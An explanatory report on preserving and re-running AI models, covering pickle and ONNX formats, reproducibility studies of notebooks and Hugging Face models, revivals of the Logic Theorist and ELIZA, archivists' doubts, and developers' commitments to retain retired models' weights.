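A file of weights may not be enough to run a model. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), developers who invent a new design must also distribute code that specifies how to use the weights. The study also warns that files in pickle, a common Python format, can run hidden commands when opened. An archivist should therefore open an unfamiliar pickle file only on an isolated machine.

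Pickle files are also short-lived. Buckley, Corpe and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML*, say that saving one doesn't count as preservation unless it is stored with a container that has the right software. They prefer ONNX, an open format that stores a model's calculations along with its weights, so that different programs can run it. Even ONNX has version problems. For a time, the newest release of the software that writes ONNX files used a default version of the format that the newest release of the main program for running them couldn't load. Saving in a slightly older version avoids this, and later releases should still accept it.

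Buckley and colleagues convert small decision-tree models, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, into ordinary C++ or Python code that needs no machine-learning library. If the occupancy model uses decision trees, the university could keep it as text that a programmer can read. The method doesn't suit large models. Physicists at CERN's ATLAS experiment used one with 125,000 trees, which would fill more than 30 million lines.

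Conversion can also lose information. One physics format doesn't record whether a program should turn the model's final score into a probability. In another case, no decision tree used the last input, so the file didn't show that this input existed. Buckley and colleagues therefore urge anyone who publishes a preserved model to include documentation and validation data. They add that the original files are often unpublished or lost, which leaves only a converted copy.

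Developers who publish a model's weights let anyone keep a copy, but the download page may not be permanent. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) examined models for analysing satellite images and maps. Developers had put 96.8 per cent of them on the code-sharing site GitHub, where an owner can delete or hide a project at any time, and only 1.6 per cent in a permanent archive with a lasting identifier.

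### Attempts to run old notebooks and models

Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, text and results in one document, are a good test because the published file usually contains the original output. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) summarises an earlier attempt to run 1.4 million of them. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) built containers for 443 notebooks connected with biomedical papers. In *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) tried 5,444 popular models from Hugging Face.

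| Material | Ran without errors | Gave the same results |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million notebooks | 24% | About 4% |
| 443 notebooks, in containers | 13% | 3% |
| 5,444 models, with the official instructions | 69% | Not tested |
| The same models, after repairs | 96% | Not tested |

The two sets of notebooks differ, so the second row doesn't show that containers make things worse. Samuel and colleagues also built their containers long after the notebooks' authors had finished. Of the 116 projects, 79 had no standard list of the libraries they needed, so a program worked out the names from the code but couldn't tell which versions the authors had used. The containers fixed installation problems in 64 of 96 projects. Many notebooks then failed for other reasons, such as missing data files, and 114 used random numbers, the current time or similar values that can change the output. Saving a container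 while a notebook still worked would avoid guessing the versions, but it could not restore a missing data file or an expired password.

With the Hugging Face models, installing missing libraries raised the average success rate from 69 to 88 per cent, and AI agents that rewrote faulty code raised it to 97 per cent. Some of the repaired programs ran but didn't use the model properly. An automatic check flagged 91 of 481 working programs, and a human expert confirmed the problem in 67, about one in seven of all the working programs. Removing every flagged program, including some valid ones, reduced the success rate to 96 per cent. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether the models' answers are right. People still download these popular models, so a collection of retired ones would probably have a lower success rate.

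People have revived much older AI programs, but it took a great deal of work. In 1955 and 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in logic and which some people regard as the first AI program. Its earliest version never ran on a computer, and Simon's wife, children and students carried out the instructions by hand. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes how Moews wrote software to run the published code. He had to supply missing instructions, stop one routine from looping forever and rewrite parts of a proof method. The repaired program proved 40 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, close to the 38 that Newell, Shaw and Simon reported for the next version. This makes their claims more believable, but it is evidence only about the repaired program, because the code as printed would have got stuck.

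Moews also revived a version from 1963, and this time the published report included sample output. After repairs, the program produced almost the same output, which is much stronger evidence that the reconstruction is faithful. Running it also revealed how one copying function had to handle an empty input, a detail the program depended on but the language's manual didn't explain. The revived program also "proved" a theorem that the original team had said was beyond the Logic Theorist. Moews and Shrager traced this to an invalid rule in the 1963 code.

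Restoring Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA took similar detective work. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) started from printouts in MIT's archives. They transcribed most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand and ran the program on an emulated IBM 7094. Several functions were missing. The team inferred from the surrounding code that one of them sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement. ELIZA held a conversation again on 21 December 2024.

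Both revivals succeeded because the programs were short and someone had printed the code. A programmer can often work out what a missing function did from the code around it, but nobody can reconstruct billions of missing weights that way. An archive that loses a modern model's weights therefore can't recover the model from its documentation.

### Kilbride's doubts about preserving AI

William Kilbride of the Digital Preservation Coalition (DPC) doubts that archives can preserve most AI systems with their present methods. In a 2023 talk published by DPC, he compared AI with the Open Archival Information System, a widely used model of what a digital archive should do. Under this model, an archive must gain enough control over its material to preserve it, define who will use it, and make it understandable to those users without the producer's help. Kilbride asked whether an archive could take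 in anything as large and scattered as an AI system, and whether it could control the system without imposing limits that made the results harder to reproduce. He also asked who the intended users would be, whether an archive could ever get enough explanatory information, and which other model might work better. He thought success was likely only for small, self-contained systems with precise, stable requirements.

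Kilbride noted that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods, so archivists could expect little help from developers. He imagined that people might one day ask a newer AI to answer in the style of GPT-4, but said they would then need to understand the limits of both systems. If a decision were disputed, such an imitation would be no better evidence than a replay with a replacement model.

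In DPC's *DP and Artificial Intelligence*, the text of a 2024 talk, Kilbride added that AI systems have "no steady state" because they learn from their own outputs. This is true of some systems but not all, because the weights of a fixed snapshot don't change, even if the software around them does. Kilbride saw some hope in open-source models, whose developers can't hide as much.

Later work supports that hope for models that people can copy, and partly answers his questions. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) calls for archivists to define AI's significant properties, the features that must survive for a preserved copy to serve its purpose. For the occupancy model, the same inputs must give the same forecast, but the control screen can look different. The study also says that archives will have to consider training data, infrastructure and software libraries, but it leaves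 open how much to keep and how much environmental impact to accept. The physicists' conversion tools and the revival of the Logic Theorist show that preservation can work when someone has the code and a way to check the result.

None of this helps with a hosted model whose weights stay with the provider. *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025) summarises Thomas Padilla's warning that future scholars may be unable to study how today's proprietary systems shaped society.

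### What developers promise to keep

Model retirement already affects published research. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42 per cent of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The true share is probably higher, because they treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one for at least one snapshot. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers who need long-term reproducibility use models with published weights and archive the weights with the paper.

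In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that the models' own interests matter, but not examining customers' past decisions. The commitment doesn't mention the software, filters and settings that surrounded each model, or give outsiders access. Anthropic hopes to reopen past models "at some point", but for now requests to most retired models fail.

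Claude Opus 3 is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through its API. An organisation that had used Opus 3 for a decision could apply for access and send the saved prompt again. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

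Commercial interest can also bring a retired model back, but an investigator can't rely on that. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some users said they needed more time with it, then announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

Outsiders generally can't use a developer's retained weights to examine a past decision. A court or regulator might be able to make a developer load an old model and run a saved request, but Anthropic's promise to retain weights doesn't give customers the right to demand this. Even then, the investigator would need everything the model received at the time, and would have to repeat the request many times to allow for chance variation.

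Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of offering them grows roughly in line with their number. But storing a model costs far less than keeping it ready to run. Qwen3-235B, the open model from the experiment on repeatable answers, has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 GB at two bytes each. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs $9.40 a month. Suppose running the model takes eight rented processors at $2 an hour each. Renting them would cost about $11,700 for a full month, or $384 for one day during an inquiry. An organisation that makes important decisions with an open model can afford to store the weights, the software and a set of test cases, and rent the processors only when someone disputes a decision.
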